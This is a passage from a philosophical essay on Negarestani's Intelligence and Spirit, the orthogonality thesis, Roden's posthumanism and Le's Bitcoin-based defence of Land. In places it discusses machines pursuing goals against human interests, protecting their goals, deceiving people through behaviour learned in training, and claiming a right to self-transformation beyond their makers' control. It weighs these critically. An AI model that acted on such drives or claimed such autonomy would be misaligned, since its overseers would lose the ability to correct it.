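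The puzzle matters for Land because he treats the passage of time as a test that everybody undergoes. But an idea can also disappear because its supporters never got a laboratory or a loan, in which case events haven't tested it.

### Three positions on orthogonality

The paperclip machine is a good test of how far the parties differ. Bostrom says it is possible, because he defines intelligence as skill at finding means, and a machine can have any amount of this skill without recognizing that paperclips are a silly goal.

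Land says the idea of a highly intelligent machine that only wants to make paperclips is confused. In "Stupid Monsters" he argues that an advanced intelligence has to work on itself, so it would examine its own values and outgrow that goal. He offers humans as evidence, since we use contraception even though evolution built us to spread our genes.

But the machine would need some standard by which to examine its values. If its only standard is the number of paperclips, wanting paperclips will always meet it. Human use of contraception doesn't show otherwise. People who use it aren't overcoming a goal of their own, because few of them ever had the goal of spreading their genes. They had desires that used to have that effect. Evolution's failure to give us its "goal" is evidence that makers may fail to instil the goals they intend, which is why people who worry about AI cite it. It isn't evidence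 that a mind will drop the goals it has.

Land can fall back on the claim that the paperclip machine would lose to a machine that wanted only intelligence. This is step 5 of his first argument, and it doesn't contradict Bostrom, who never said that every possible mind would compete successfully against others.

Negarestani doesn't mention Bostrom in the 2025 essay, so the rationalist position on orthogonality is an inference from what he and Brassier say about reasons. Imagine a paperclip machine that can give and ask for reasons. It complains when people take its steel without asking, but it takes theirs without asking. If it is bound by reasons, then when somebody points this out it has to give up the complaint, stop taking the steel, or explain why its own case is different. Its goals are also commitments, and commitments can be mistaken, so some goals are harder for it to defend than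 others, and it isn't indifferent among them. The rationalists reject orthogonality in this sense.

It is uncertain how much the rationalists gain from this argument. The machine could drop its complaint and declare that everyone may take whatever steel they can get, which would be consistent but wouldn't protect anyone weaker than the machine. Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, and consistency alone doesn't refute him. A rationalist can add that reasoners need one another to catch their mistakes, so no reasoner can treat the others as raw material without damaging its own thinking. This is a better argument, but a machine that could run a million copies of itself might get all the criticism it needed from them.

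The rationalists also disagree with Bostrom less than they seem to. He is talking about skill at finding means, which a system can have without being able to give a reason for anything. The rationalists are talking about agents that can give reasons, and they may be right that such agents wouldn't turn the world into paperclips. But if one of these agents had to compete with a machine that was merely skilful, we couldn't tell from their argument which would win.

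## Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit, 2018

If a machine that can give reasons differs in kind from one that is merely skilful, the rationalists need to explain what a machine would need in order to give reasons. Negarestani attempts this in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He asks what something would have to do to count as a mind, and imagines that we had to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a machine, or a group of machines, with at least all the abilities that people use to know things and to act.

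*Reengineering Philosophy*, a document about the book from its publisher, Urbanomic, describes the central chapters as a "toy model". The model, which isn't meant as a design, starts from a simple automaton with sensors, and Negarestani asks what else it would need before we recognised it as intelligent. Answering this means deciding which human features a mind requires and which are accidents of our species. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, a talk that shares its title with part of the book, he says that people learn from a toy model by playing with it and then breaking it against the real world.

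### Minds and money

Negarestani is still a functionalist, and holds that mind "is only what it does". Money is a useful comparison. Coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer have no material in common, and all are money because of what people do with them. But some materials would make a poor currency, such as sand on a beach, where people could help themselves to it. Likewise, Negarestani thinks many materials could support a mind, but only if they support certain activities organised in a certain way.

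Negarestani complains about theories that describe the activities of mind so loosely that everything qualifies. Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, quotes his remark that such a theory would give a mind to a rock or a piece of "swiss cheese". Le thinks Land can answer all the book's objections to him, but Le summarises its chapters carefully.

Negarestani takes from Hegel the claim that a mind exists only within a community, much as a banknote has value only where people will accept it. Hegel's word *Geist*, the "spirit" of the title, here means roughly the shared life of agents who recognise one another, rather than a ghost or a soul. Each agent holds the others answerable for what they say and do, and accepts being held answerable in turn.

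A woman can't become a judge just by putting on a robe. Other people have to accept her rulings, and she has to accept that a higher court may overturn them. In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a sympathetic review of Negarestani's book, Moynihan (2019) quotes the Hegel scholar Robert Pippin's remark that priests, knights and citizens are not "natural kinds". Moynihan thinks having a mind is the same sort of achievement, which nobody gets simply by being born.

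Negarestani argues that an agent can make judgements about its own experience only by modelling them on a language it shares with others. His reasoning is close to Wittgenstein's private language argument. Wittgenstein imagines someone who invents a private sign for a sensation and writes it in her diary whenever the sensation returns. If she misremembers which sensation she meant, nothing can reveal the mistake. Whatever seems right to her will count as right, so there is no difference between using the sign correctly and thinking that she does.

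Negarestani also thinks that people do much of their thinking in language. According to *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, he treats language as a medium for storing thoughts and for thinking, as well as for communicating. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. Because Kempe had written out his reasoning, Heawood could check it and find an error that Kempe might never have noticed himself.

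### Kanzi's education

Negarestani names his automaton Kanzi, after a bonobo who learned to communicate with artificial symbols. Over several chapters he adds one ability after another.

At first Kanzi has sensors and a few preferences, such as keeping itself running. Negarestani places Kanzi in the opening of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Something fuzzy and grey comes out from behind another fuzzy thing, approaches a black shape and makes a noise. We would say that a monkey has left a bush and walked up to a monolith, but Kanzi has none of these concepts. To register that one thing is behind another, it must still place both in relation to itself. So Negarestani thinks that even the simplest awareness of things requires a point of view in space. A device without one could react to greyness, but it couldn't tell one grey thing from two.

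Kanzi also needs a sense of time. Someone who forgot each stroke of a clock as soon as it ended would never know it had struck twelve. Similarly, Kanzi has to remember its earlier glimpses of the grey thing and put them in order before it can be aware of anything moving. It can then anticipate where the grey thing will go next.

Negarestani takes these steps from Kant, who held that the mind has to put experience together rather than receive it ready-made. In the talk, he compares the process to building a Lego robot. The blocks stand for glimpses of an object, and the picture of the robot stands for a concept, which determines how the blocks fit together. Kanzi can now lay out the blocks in order, but it doesn't have the picture.

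At this point Kanzi can't be wrong about anything either. If it expects the grey thing on the left and the thing appears on the right, Kanzi adjusts, but it never claimed that the thing would be on the left. Negarestani therefore gives it a device for making sounds and introduces it to two automata who can already talk, Sue and Matata, who share their names with the primatologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and the adoptive mother of the real Kanzi, a bonobo. (The real Kanzi picked up his first symbols while researchers were trying to teach Matata, who never learned many.) When the grey thing goes behind the monolith, the others make a particular sound, and Kanzi learns to pair the sound with the situation. It now has a label for something it was already aware of, and can use the label to keep track of its own awareness.

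The other agents then contradict Kanzi. The grey thing might vanish from Kanzi's view while Sue, who is standing somewhere else, reports that it is behind the monolith. To make sense of her report, Kanzi has to distinguish how things look from its own position from how they are. Negarestani thinks an agent needs this distinction because without it there is nothing for a judgement to be right or wrong about. In *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, an interview with Gironi from about the time the book came out, he said that an enemy is someone who gives us "a perspective otherwise unavailable". He was talking about politics, but Sue, though not an enemy, also gives Kanzi a perspective it would otherwise lack.

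Kanzi's labels still work like alarm calls, each of which goes with one kind of situation. Negarestani says that an animal's alarm call doesn't tell the others what sort of predator is coming or where it is. This isn't quite true of vervet monkeys, which have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but a vervet can't combine its calls to say that a leopard was by the river and has now gone.

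To get further, Kanzi has to break its continuous noises into a small stock of distinct sounds that mean nothing by themselves, like the letters *p*, *a* and *t*, which can be arranged into "pat", "tap" or "apt". The sounds can then stand in relations to one another as well as to things, so Kanzi can say that the grey thing was there and is now next to the monolith. If it had a separate label for each situation, it would need a new one every time anything moved, and it could not deny what someone else had said.

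Kanzi has to learn what follows from its sentences, as anyone who calls a tomato red must, because even a recording can produce sentences. If Kanzi calls something red, and accepts Sue's reply that it is really red mixed with blue, Kanzi has to call it purple instead and draw different conclusions.

Negarestani describes such exchanges using ludics, a theory by the logician Jean-Yves Girard that treats logic as a kind of interaction between two players. He also borrows the idea of an open harness from the computer scientist Peter Wegner. A harness enables a horse to pull a cart by restricting its movements. Similarly, Kanzi can say something definite only because Sue's objections restrict what Kanzi may say.

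Kanzi's education ends with self-criticism. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that engineers might program a child's mind and teach it, instead of programming an adult's. Negarestani develops this into a curriculum. He puts words such as "possible" and "must" near its foundation, because a learner can't get a rule just by observing what people do. With these words Kanzi can consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and ask whether its own rules are good ones.

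Negarestani calls a beginner at this a CHILD, an acronym for "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree" that he takes from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg. In the final scene, Kanzi sits under the stars and eats a marshmallow toasted over its own fire. The real Kanzi, a bonobo, once did much the same after signing for a stick and a marshmallow.

### Necessary steps, or the ones we took?

Kanzi develops much like a human child. It looks around, learns names from its elders and then starts arguing with them. Negarestani is aware of the danger of modelling AGI too closely on humans. In his talk, he says that an AGI should have the abilities that make us minds but needn't have our body or brain. He calls this soft parochialism. Hard parochialists, in his terms, take some common ability, such as predicting what comes next, and assume that enough of it adds up to general intelligence. He thinks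 soft parochialism is necessary but not sufficient, because we might still unknowingly include our own quirks among the requirements.

His main example concerns time. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained why ice melts in a warm drink by counting arrangements of molecules. Far more arrangements correspond to a lukewarm drink than to a warm drink with ice in it, so the drink will almost certainly become lukewarm. Physicists call this an increase in entropy.

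But a count of arrangements doesn't distinguish the future from the past. If all we know is that the glass now holds a half-melted ice cube, the same count implies that the cube was probably smaller ten minutes ago. We know it was bigger only because we assume the past was more orderly. Boltzmann came to think that this assumption needed explaining, and suspected that the direction of time was an illusion due to our "specially restricted viewpoint". Negarestani takes this as a warning that we easily mistake features of our experience for features of the world.

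The warning applies to his own list as well. Kanzi's sense of before and after comes early in its education, and if that might be a local habit, the dialogues that come later might be too. He concedes that using ourselves as the model is "incomplete at best and fundamentally crude at worst". So the list is provisional, and we have to test its items separately. (The sense of time may survive, since any creature with a memory in our part of the universe would probably share our bias.)

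Negarestani argues from an ability we have to what it requires, so at most he shows that a condition is necessary for that ability. This works well for symbols and inference. Any agent, human or not, must be able to combine signs to deny a claim, and must be able to deny a claim to take part in an argument.

His case that a community is necessary is less secure. Kanzi couldn't distinguish appearance from reality if nothing ever corrected it, but other agents aren't the only source of correction. A castaway could find out by herself that a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. Negarestani can reply that she learned what a mistake is from other people before she was shipwrecked, and that two instruments can give conflicting readings without either making a claim. This is a good reply to the castaway example, but it doesn't show that a creature that had always been alone couldn't learn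 to hold itself to a standard.

In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, a single ocean covers a planet and keeps the planet's orbit stable, and scientists argue for generations about whether the ocean thinks. Negarestani could say that regulating an orbit is no more a judgement than regulating a room's temperature. His argument would be weaker if he said that the ocean couldn't be making judgements because it had nobody to talk to, since it might be making judgements that we couldn't recognise.

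Even if Negarestani is right about the community, it needn't include human beings. He often describes mind as a system of many agents, and two of the agents in the book, Sue and Matata, are automata. A company could run a thousand agents in one building, where they would correct one another and never consult anyone outside.

The order of the steps looks least necessary of all. Engineers have since trained language models mainly on text, and have often taught them to handle images only later. If such a system ever comes to give and ask for reasons in the full sense, it will have learned sentences about monkeys and bushes before it saw either. That would be evidence that the steps need not come in the order Kanzi takes them. It would also support the claim that nobody acquires a language alone, because the system would have learned from text that people wrote.

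### Intelligence and the intelligible

Negarestani argues throughout the book that intelligence is necessarily linked to the intelligible, meaning whatever can be understood. He means that someone who calls a thing intelligent should be able to explain why. He also means that intelligence consists in making more of the world understandable, so it can't grow merely by accumulating power or information.

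Negarestani writes that "prediction isn't explanation", and counts the ability to explain as part of general intelligence. For example, a harbour master with two centuries of tide records could predict next week's high water to the minute without knowing that the moon causes the tides. Someone who knows this can also say what would happen if the moon were twice as far away, and roughly what tides to expect in a place with no records.

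The intelligible includes more than facts. Negarestani told Gironi that some things are intelligible as theory, some as practice and some as matters of value. A doctor who understands a disease may not know how to treat it, and if she does, she may still have to decide whether the treatment is worth its side effects to a dying man. People can get better at answering all three kinds of question. Negarestani thinks present-day education separates them, so scientists stop discussing values and other people discuss values without much interest in the facts.

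According to Le, Negarestani takes the idea of a single ascent from Plato, whose *Republic* describes a climb from shadows and opinions up to the Good. His version of the Good is the process of making ourselves and the world more intelligible, so it has no last step.

Negarestani thinks an intelligence can also improve itself by making itself intelligible. Medical researchers, for example, found that they judged patients' progress more generously when they knew who had taken the new drug, so they invented trials in which neither doctor nor patient knows. Their brains were as prone to wishful thinking as before, but they understood this flaw well enough to work around it.

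Something can improve without understanding itself. Natural selection improved the eye, and engineers improve programs by automatic trial and error. Neither the eye nor the program has any concept of the standard by which it improved. Negarestani is interested in agents that can ask whether such a standard is good.

This account of intelligence leads to his answer to the nihilists, including Land and the Brassier of *Nihil Unbound*. He accepts that all life will eventually end, but denies that this gives anyone a reason to think or act differently. A judge in a town about to be flooded for a reservoir still has every reason to reach a fair verdict in her last case. In Negarestani's terms, intelligence acts from ends like truth and justice, which no particular result completes, however much time there is. He is right that extinction doesn't refute such ends, though a judge who knew that nobody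 would ever read her judgment might fairly spend less time on its details.

### Against superintelligence as sheer capability

Negarestani is dismissive of the idea of a superintelligence that vastly exceeds us in power and whose thoughts we can't begin to imagine. He told Gironi that intelligence without the work of making things intelligible is "a conservative humanist scam". He accuses people who refuse to say what intelligence requires of modelling it on themselves. They imagine something utterly alien but give it an ambitious man's desire for more resources, no rivals and eternal life. This criticism fits a good deal of science fiction, but it is less fair to Omohundro, who derived such drives from the logic of pursuing any goal rather than simply assuming them.

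Negarestani also argues that the frightening machine of the usual stories must have capacities it is supposed to lack. The machine negotiates, persuades, threatens and plots. He says that an agent can't do these things on purpose without some knowledge of itself and of others, and that this knowledge requires the language and company that Kanzi needed.

This seems right for a machine that talks a government into surrendering, but it isn't true of deception in general. A cuckoo chick makes a begging call that sounds like a whole nest of hungry reed warblers, and its foster parents wear themselves out feeding it. The chick knows nothing about reed warblers or lying. A machine could likewise exploit us by means that happened to work during its training.

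In an appendix, Negarestani criticizes an ideal reasoner that he attributes to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the dangers of AI. This reasoner learns only by induction, revising the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. According to Le, Negarestani objects, following Hume, that past regularities don't guarantee future ones. He adds Bertrand Russell's puzzle that the universe might have begun five minutes ago, complete with our memories, so induction can't establish that its own records are accurate. Preferring simple theories doesn't help, because a false theory can be simpler than the true one. Negarestani concludes that a general intelligence must combine several methods of inquiry.

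The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Hume's problem, since people face the same problem and get by. We also can't infer much from Hume's problem about what an inductive training process can produce. Natural selection uses one crude test, whether an animal leaves descendants, and it eventually produced people who can reason about induction.

Negarestani's most consequential claim, quoted by Moynihan, is that an artificial agent with the full range of human conceptual abilities "can have neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if somebody originally wired it to maximise paperclips. As Le puts it, we then needn't fear a malevolent AGI, because any true AGI could revise its goals in discussion with others.

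But an agent that can revise a goal may never do so. Many intelligent people have stuck to a bad cause until they died. And if a reasoning machine can't have fixed goals, it can't have a fixed goal of treating us well either, so the claim removes a reason for confidence as well as a reason for fear.

Moynihan thinks that people who worry about paperclip machines and people who, like Land, welcome runaway intelligence both confuse two meanings of "possible", namely what can happen and what the rules allow. In chess, a player can physically put a bishop on any square, but the rules only let it move diagonally. Nobody could discover the rules just by counting where bishops end up. Moynihan says that someone who recognises only what can happen has no notion of a better move and can only ask for more, which is why they picture superintelligence as something that maximises.

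This is a very good criticism of Land, who treats whatever grows as its own justification. Moynihan explains why growth can't supply a standard. But Bostrom can agree that "better" doesn't mean "more" and still worry that a powerful machine might pursue more anyway, just as someone who knows the rules of chess can still cheat. Showing that norms are real and that language depends on them doesn't show that a machine will act on them. Moynihan says only that the fears are "likely overwrought", but he also attributes his opponents' views to *Geistschmerz*, a resentment of the burdens of thinking. The rationalists object when Land treats arguments as symptoms, so they should probably avoid doing so themselves.

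### The child who outgrows the parent

Moynihan takes his title from William Wordsworth's line "The Child is father of the Man". In 1784 Kant described enlightenment as people growing out of an immaturity for which they are responsible, and Moynihan reads Kanzi's story as an enlightenment in miniature. Nobody is born an adult, and children have to do their own growing up. Moynihan thinks the same is true of minds in general, so that there is "no intelligence without first having achieved it".

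Negarestani's functionalism makes this hard to accept literally. Suppose that Kanzi completes its education and an engineer then copies its software to a second machine. The copy can do everything that Kanzi can. If mind is only what it does, the copy has a mind, although it was never a child and has achieved nothing. Moynihan could reply that having a mind is a status as well as a skill, just as someone who practises medicine brilliantly with forged credentials still isn't a licensed doctor. But Sue and Matata could grant the copy that status after a conversation. It wouldn't need a childhood, though it would need their recognition and a language that somebody had developed.

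In another sense the child is us. Negarestani calls human beings "the prehistory of intelligence", and Moynihan says that any later minds will be bound to remember us as their past, however imperfect we were. Being remembered as ancestors doesn't guarantee good treatment, since we know that we descend from fish and we still eat them. Moynihan has in mind something more like a judge's relation to earlier cases, which have some authority over her because her own authority comes from them. But a court can study a precedent with great respect and still overrule it, so this kind of remembrance may not protect us either.

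The figure of the child is more persuasive as a guide to what we owe artificial minds. Negarestani told Gironi that education should have autonomy as its premise and not just as its result, so teachers have to treat a pupil from the start as someone who will one day judge for herself. Sue and Matata, whom Triple Ampersand (2019) calls Kanzi's "doting adult guardians", have to talk to Kanzi before it can understand them, as human parents talk to babies. If they waited until Kanzi was ready for a conversation, it would never have one. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to treat a machine as a possible participant in reasoning somewhat before they are sure that it is one.

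Educating a mind in this way also rules out designing it to keep our opinions for ever. Negarestani said in the interview that human beings have always taken risks with what they might become, against their ancestors' judgement and despite ideas of a fixed human nature. If we think we were entitled to take those risks, he argued, we have "no good justification" for denying that right to the minds that come after us, whether they are our children or something else. He also said that a politics without concern for the next generations, "whoever or whatever they might be", is an extension of our selfishness.

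The argument from equal treatment is sound within limits. If origin doesn't matter to whether someone is a reasoner, it can't by itself justify giving one reasoner fewer freedoms than another. But Negarestani speaks of an *informed* gamble, and children gain the right to take such risks gradually. Parents hold a toddler's hand near a busy road and let go years later, when they have seen her cross safely many times. They can do this because a child grows up slowly and isn't stronger than they are in the meantime. Kanzi's guardians might not have eighteen years, and once there were thousands of copies of Kanzi, they might not be able to supervise it this way at all.

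It also matters who would bear the loss. A grown daughter doesn't need her parents' permission to put her savings into a restaurant, though they may tell her it is a terrible idea, but she does need it to mortgage their house. A machine that set out to transform itself and its surroundings would very often be risking what belongs to us. Treating it as our equal would give it a right to put its case to us and give us a right to refuse.

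## Is reason only a human standard? The dispute of 2014 to 2019

Negarestani worked out what a mind requires by studying human beings and removing whatever seemed peculiar to them. Two critics thought he hadn't removed enough. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University in Britain, argued that nobody can know in advance whether our technological descendants would give and ask for reasons. Le, who had already defended Land against Brassier, argued that a machine can determine what is true without anyone giving reasons. Both accused the rationalists of mistaking a human habit for a requirement of thought, an error the rationalists often find in others.

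### The disconnection thesis

Debates about human enhancement are usually about whether technology would improve or degrade people. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden objects that both sides treat our successors as versions of ourselves. He starts from speculative posthumanism, which is only the claim that some human technical process could produce powerful agents that aren't human. Unlike transhumanists, who want to enhance capacities such as intelligence, he doesn't claim that this would be good.

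Roden then has to explain what would make these agents nonhuman, and he does so without listing properties that all humans share. *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) starts from what he calls the Wide Human, the system of people and the things that depend on them and serve them, including toothbrushes and pet pigs. People depend on the system too, since few of us could multiply large numbers without the numerals and methods that earlier people worked out. Anything the system produces by technical means counts as a descendant, including a genetically altered child or a program written by another program.

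Under Roden's disconnection thesis, a descendant becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to live and act outside the Wide Human. Roden calls such beings "feral". A harvesting robot that needs its manufacturer's spare parts is part of the Wide Human, however clever it is. If it could mine its own metal, build its own replacements and pursue purposes nobody had set for it, it would be posthuman. An abandoned phone no longer serves anyone either, but Roden excludes it because it isn't an agent.

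Roden compares disconnection to a new species splitting off. When birds on an island can no longer breed with those on the mainland, biologists can call them a new species without finding an essence they have lost. The comparison leaves open what posthumans would be like, so much depends on what Roden means by an agent.

### Must every agent give reasons?

Roden distinguishes two kinds of posthumanism. The bounded kind holds that certain conditions apply to every possible agent, and that we can discover them by thinking about our own agency. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017), sets out the argument in steps:

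1. There are constraints on thinking and acting that all agents satisfy.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can work out that these constraints apply to all agents.
3. Human beings know that they are agents.
4. So human beings can work out that all agents satisfy the constraints.
5. Posthumans would be agents.
6. So human beings can know in advance that posthumans would satisfy the constraints.

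Roden counts Negarestani and Brassier as bounded posthumanists because they think any serious intelligence must have a place in the space of reasons. If they are right, a posthuman might have a bizarre body and stranger habits, but we could still ask it to justify itself. Roden defends unbounded posthumanism, which leaves this open. Posthumans might be talkative and sociable, or they might differ from us in ways we can't imagine until someone makes a posthuman.

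This view needs a much less demanding idea of an agent. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) describes a minimal agent as a system that maintains itself by exploiting the world around it. He measures this ability by what he calls functional autonomy, which is unrelated to Negarestani's functional autonomy of reason. For example, a fox has a lot of functional autonomy in Roden's sense, and a person who develops arthritis loses some.

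One of Roden's cases from 2013 suggests how a capable agent might do without reasons. Suppose our descendants connected their brains to a shared workspace where they could think together in some rich format other than language. They might stop talking and eventually lose the ability to have thoughts that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white. They would have left the game of giving and asking for reasons, yet they might be far better than we are at medicine or building bridges.

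### Where the rules come from

The rationalists argue against such creatures, or at least against saying that they believe anything. Roden finds the clearest form of this argument in the work of the American philosopher Donald Davidson. To believe something is to hold it true, and Davidson thought that nobody can do this without understanding that they might be mistaken. That understanding requires the concept of belief, which a person can apply to others only if they share a language. Davidson allowed that we say a dog knows its master is home, but if the master is also a bank president, we have no idea how to tell whether the dog knows that the bank president is home.

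Brandom agrees, and explains beliefs by the norms that govern what people say. Roden objects that Brandom can't explain how norms arose. The difficulty comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose a pupil has never added any number larger than 56. All her answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke invented called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Nothing in her past answers shows which rule she has been following.

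Brandom himself uses this puzzle to show that a norm can't be just a regularity in behaviour. In his account, norms arise when creatures treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect. Our ancestors could do this before they had language, by punishing some acts and letting others pass. Roden, following the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, turns the puzzle against this account. A doorman in a community without language, for example, might let in people with tickets. His behaviour fits the rule that ticket-holders may enter, but it also fits the rule that ticket-holders may enter if they were born within five miles, and even a rule that nobody may enter, which he keeps breaking by mistake. If we say that he *thinks* a ticket entitles people to enter, we already credit him with the kind of thought that the theory was supposed to explain.

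A defender can say that the doorman follows whichever rule an ideally rational observer would attribute to him. Roden replies that this relies on an observer whose own understanding remains unexplained. He makes the same complaint about Brassier in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*. If we don't know what it takes to be an interpreter, we can't claim that every interpreter must be like us.

This is a real gap, and it made it hard for Negarestani to say why the sales department's practice contained a norm of accuracy. The blogger divinecuration suggests, in *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), that parts of Brandom's recent work on Hegel can be read as a reply. There Brandom compares norms to the common law, where each judge makes an earlier ruling more definite by applying it, and later judges do the same to hers. So there needn't be a fact today about exactly which rule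 people are following. But judges can already reason, so the comparison helps explain how norms become definite, but not how the first ones arose.

Still, failing to explain how something arises doesn't show that we can do without it. The rationalists have a separate reason to think that judgement requires a standard in Wittgenstein's example of the diarist, which doesn't depend on Brandom's account of punishment.

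Roden also attacks the assumption that we can learn about all agents by reflecting on ourselves. He calls an experience "dark" when having it gives us little or no understanding of it. For example, time seems to flow continuously, but nobody can attend to it closely enough to check. He thinks our ability to interpret one another is dark too, because we interpret each other without knowing how we do it. This is close to Bakker's point about blind spots, but Roden applies it to what happens between speakers, where Bakker's criticism had the least force against Negarestani.

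Roden has the easier task, because he needs to show only that the rationalists haven't ruled out agents without reasons, not that such agents are possible. In effect, he turns Brassier's Prometheanism against Brassier by asking why the space of reasons should be the one limit fixed in advance.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

His most extreme example is the hyperplastic agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. He assumes, as Davidson did, that beliefs and desires depend on physical states but that nobody can infer one from the other. A hyperplastic agent therefore couldn't work out whether a planned change to itself would delete its belief that Lima is the capital of Peru, or its wish to sail round the world. Since words like "belief" and "wish" wouldn't help it predict what it was about to become, it would have no use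 for them. And since we understand one another by attributing beliefs and wishes, we couldn't understand it.

The argument overlooks trial and error. Doctors couldn't deduce from chemistry that morphine would dull pain, but they could give it to patients and see. A hyperplastic agent could likewise keep a record of which changes had altered its wishes. Roden could answer that an agent that kept changing its structure would soon make its old records useless, but the agent would then have a good reason to leave some parts alone. Omohundro expected machines to protect their goals, and a machine that couldn't tell whether its next alteration would delete its goals would be very bad at achieving them. Roden presents hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that may be impossible in a world like ours.

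He was also more cautious in 2013. He denies that humans have a fixed essence, so he argued then that there can't be a fixed set of things humans are unable to understand. Posthumans might baffle us for a long time, but disconnection could happen by degrees, and people who could think in both the old and new formats might interpret between the two sides. This is a better answer to the hyperplastic agent than most of what the rationalists have written, and it is close to Negarestani's view that what humans can do is open to revision.

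Roden argues that if we can't judge posthuman lives until some exist, then anyone who wants to judge them has an interest in making posthumans or becoming one. He answers the objection that this is reckless by arguing that a rule against every technology with uncertain effects would forbid nearly everything, while a milder rule would require evidence of harm that won't exist until the technology is almost ready.

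But the critic of the altered mosquitoes would object to this, because nobody could call the posthumans back either. The reviewer of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that posthumans could be agents without being moral agents, and that we might then be near the end of morality as we know it.

### Le's defence of Land

Roden attacks the rationalists without taking Land's side, whereas Le sides with Land. Le finds ten objections to Land in *Intelligence and Spirit*, although the book never names Land, and answers them using *Crypto-Current*, a book about Bitcoin that Land began publishing in draft on his blog in late 2018.

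Three of Negarestani's objections are about the human. He says that intelligence requires a community, that antihumanists keep a fixed picture of the human, and that they rely on this picture again when they imagine time sweeping humanity away. Le answers that Land can accept nearly all of this. Land can agree that human beings live by language and keep revising their norms, and still think that there are other kinds of intelligence, some of them superior. On this reading, it is Negarestani who treats a trait of human intelligence as universal.

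Negarestani also mocks a "greedy sceptic", who claims nobody can know anything and then presents a lavish theory of how things are. Le says Land never denied that reason can discover things, and only asks whether it is the best way to do so. This seems a fair reading of *Crypto-Current*, though less so of Land's work in the 1990s, when he announced that "we no longer judge at all".

Negarestani argues that stories about superintelligence take social abilities for granted, and that induction isn't enough for general intelligence. Le replies that Negarestani's real targets here are Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He adds that if intelligence combines many methods, as Negarestani says, there could be many combinations. One alternative he mentions is connectionism, the approach to AI in which complex behaviour emerges from large numbers of simple linked units. But connectionism is a view about how to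 build a mind, and it needn't conflict with Negarestani's claim about what a mind must be able to do, since a network of simple units might learn to give reasons.

Negarestani has three further objections about norms. He thinks Land's picture fails to distinguish causes from reasons, so that even a galaxy might have a mind. He denies that a self-organising process is really intelligent if it can't set its own norms, and he denies that extinction gives anyone a reason for anything. Le answers all three with the argument that led Land to Pythia. He concludes that the norm of becoming more intelligent is built into every intelligent system, and that anyone who neglects it will probably disappear.

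Negarestani's remark about oxygen and writing applies here too. Le also groups Negarestani with Bostrom as a believer in orthogonality. That can't be right, because Le himself reports that Negarestani thinks a reasoning machine would revise its goals.

The last objection is that capitalism isn't the final form of society, since people can adopt new norms and replace it. Le says that Land doesn't think capitalism is final in the sense of finished, because capital survives by constantly destroying its own older forms. This would answer a claim that capitalism never changes, but Negarestani was asking whether people could choose something else. Le answers that the market decides what works whatever people think, and *Crypto-Current* is meant to show how a mechanism could decide anything at all.

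### Decisions without a referee

The basic difficulty with digital money is that files are easy to copy. Alice could send a coin to Bob and then send the same coin to Carol. A bank prevents this by keeping the accounts, so its customers have to trust it. With Bitcoin, thousands of computers keep copies of one public ledger, the blockchain. To add a page of new payments, a computer has to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses, though the others can check the solution at once. The first to solve it receives some coins, and everyone builds on the version of the ledger that contains the most computing work. If Alice pays both Bob and Carol with the same coin, only one of the payments ends up in the ledger, and to reverse it she would have to outpace the rest of the network.

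Land thinks Bitcoin does the job of critical philosophy better than philosophers do. Kant separated reality from appearances by reasoning about what we can know, and Bitcoin separates real payments from duplicates automatically. Land writes that it "produces binding decisions without a referee". He compares its users to generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, when some of the messengers may be traitors. The computing work put into each message lets the generals check it without trusting anyone's judgement. Le concludes that reason only approximates reality and has to keep correcting itself, whereas the blockchain settles what is real and leaves nothing to debate.

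This is partly right. People often build machines because they don't trust one another's judgement. Photo-finish cameras, for example, now settle most arguments between officials about which sprinter finished first. But officials, not the camera, chose the rule that a runner finishes when her torso crosses the line rather than her hand, and they ignore the picture if they discover that the camera was pointing the wrong way.

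Bitcoin has needed the same sort of correction. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create more than 184 billion bitcoins, although its designer had intended a limit of 21 million. The network added the transaction to its ledger. If the ledger is the ultimate criterion of what is real, as Land says, then those coins were real. The developers called them a mistake and issued corrected software within hours, and the users who installed it built a new version of the ledger that overtook the old one. The corrected version won by containing more computational work, so Land could say that work still settled the matter, but people put their work into that version because they had a reason to think the other one was wrong.

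This supports the answer that Negarestani gave to Le in 2025. He accuses Le of replacing criteria with a mechanism, declaring the mechanism beyond question, and then dismissing objections as interference. He argues that a feedback loop "cannot legislate the norms by which its outputs are assessed". For Negarestani, a result is objective only if people can challenge it, somebody owes them a reply, and a record lets them tell learning from mere amplification, not merely because nobody can change it.

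Le thinks it is an advantage that the ledger leaves no room for error. Wittgenstein's diarist can't be wrong about her private sign either, because nothing would count as a mistake. This is mostly harmless for the ownership of coins, since owning a bitcoin is little more than having it in the ledger. But if Alice pays Bob for a car and he never delivers it, the ledger still shows a valid payment. To show that the mechanism can replace reasoning, Le would need an example of it settling a question about the world outside its own records, and he gives none.

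Negarestani's argument is incomplete too, because he shows that a mechanism needs a standard from somewhere else but not that only a community of speakers could supply one. Le could still be right that some other intelligence might judge better than we do, even though Bitcoin is a poor example of one.

### Could there be an intelligence we couldn't recognise?

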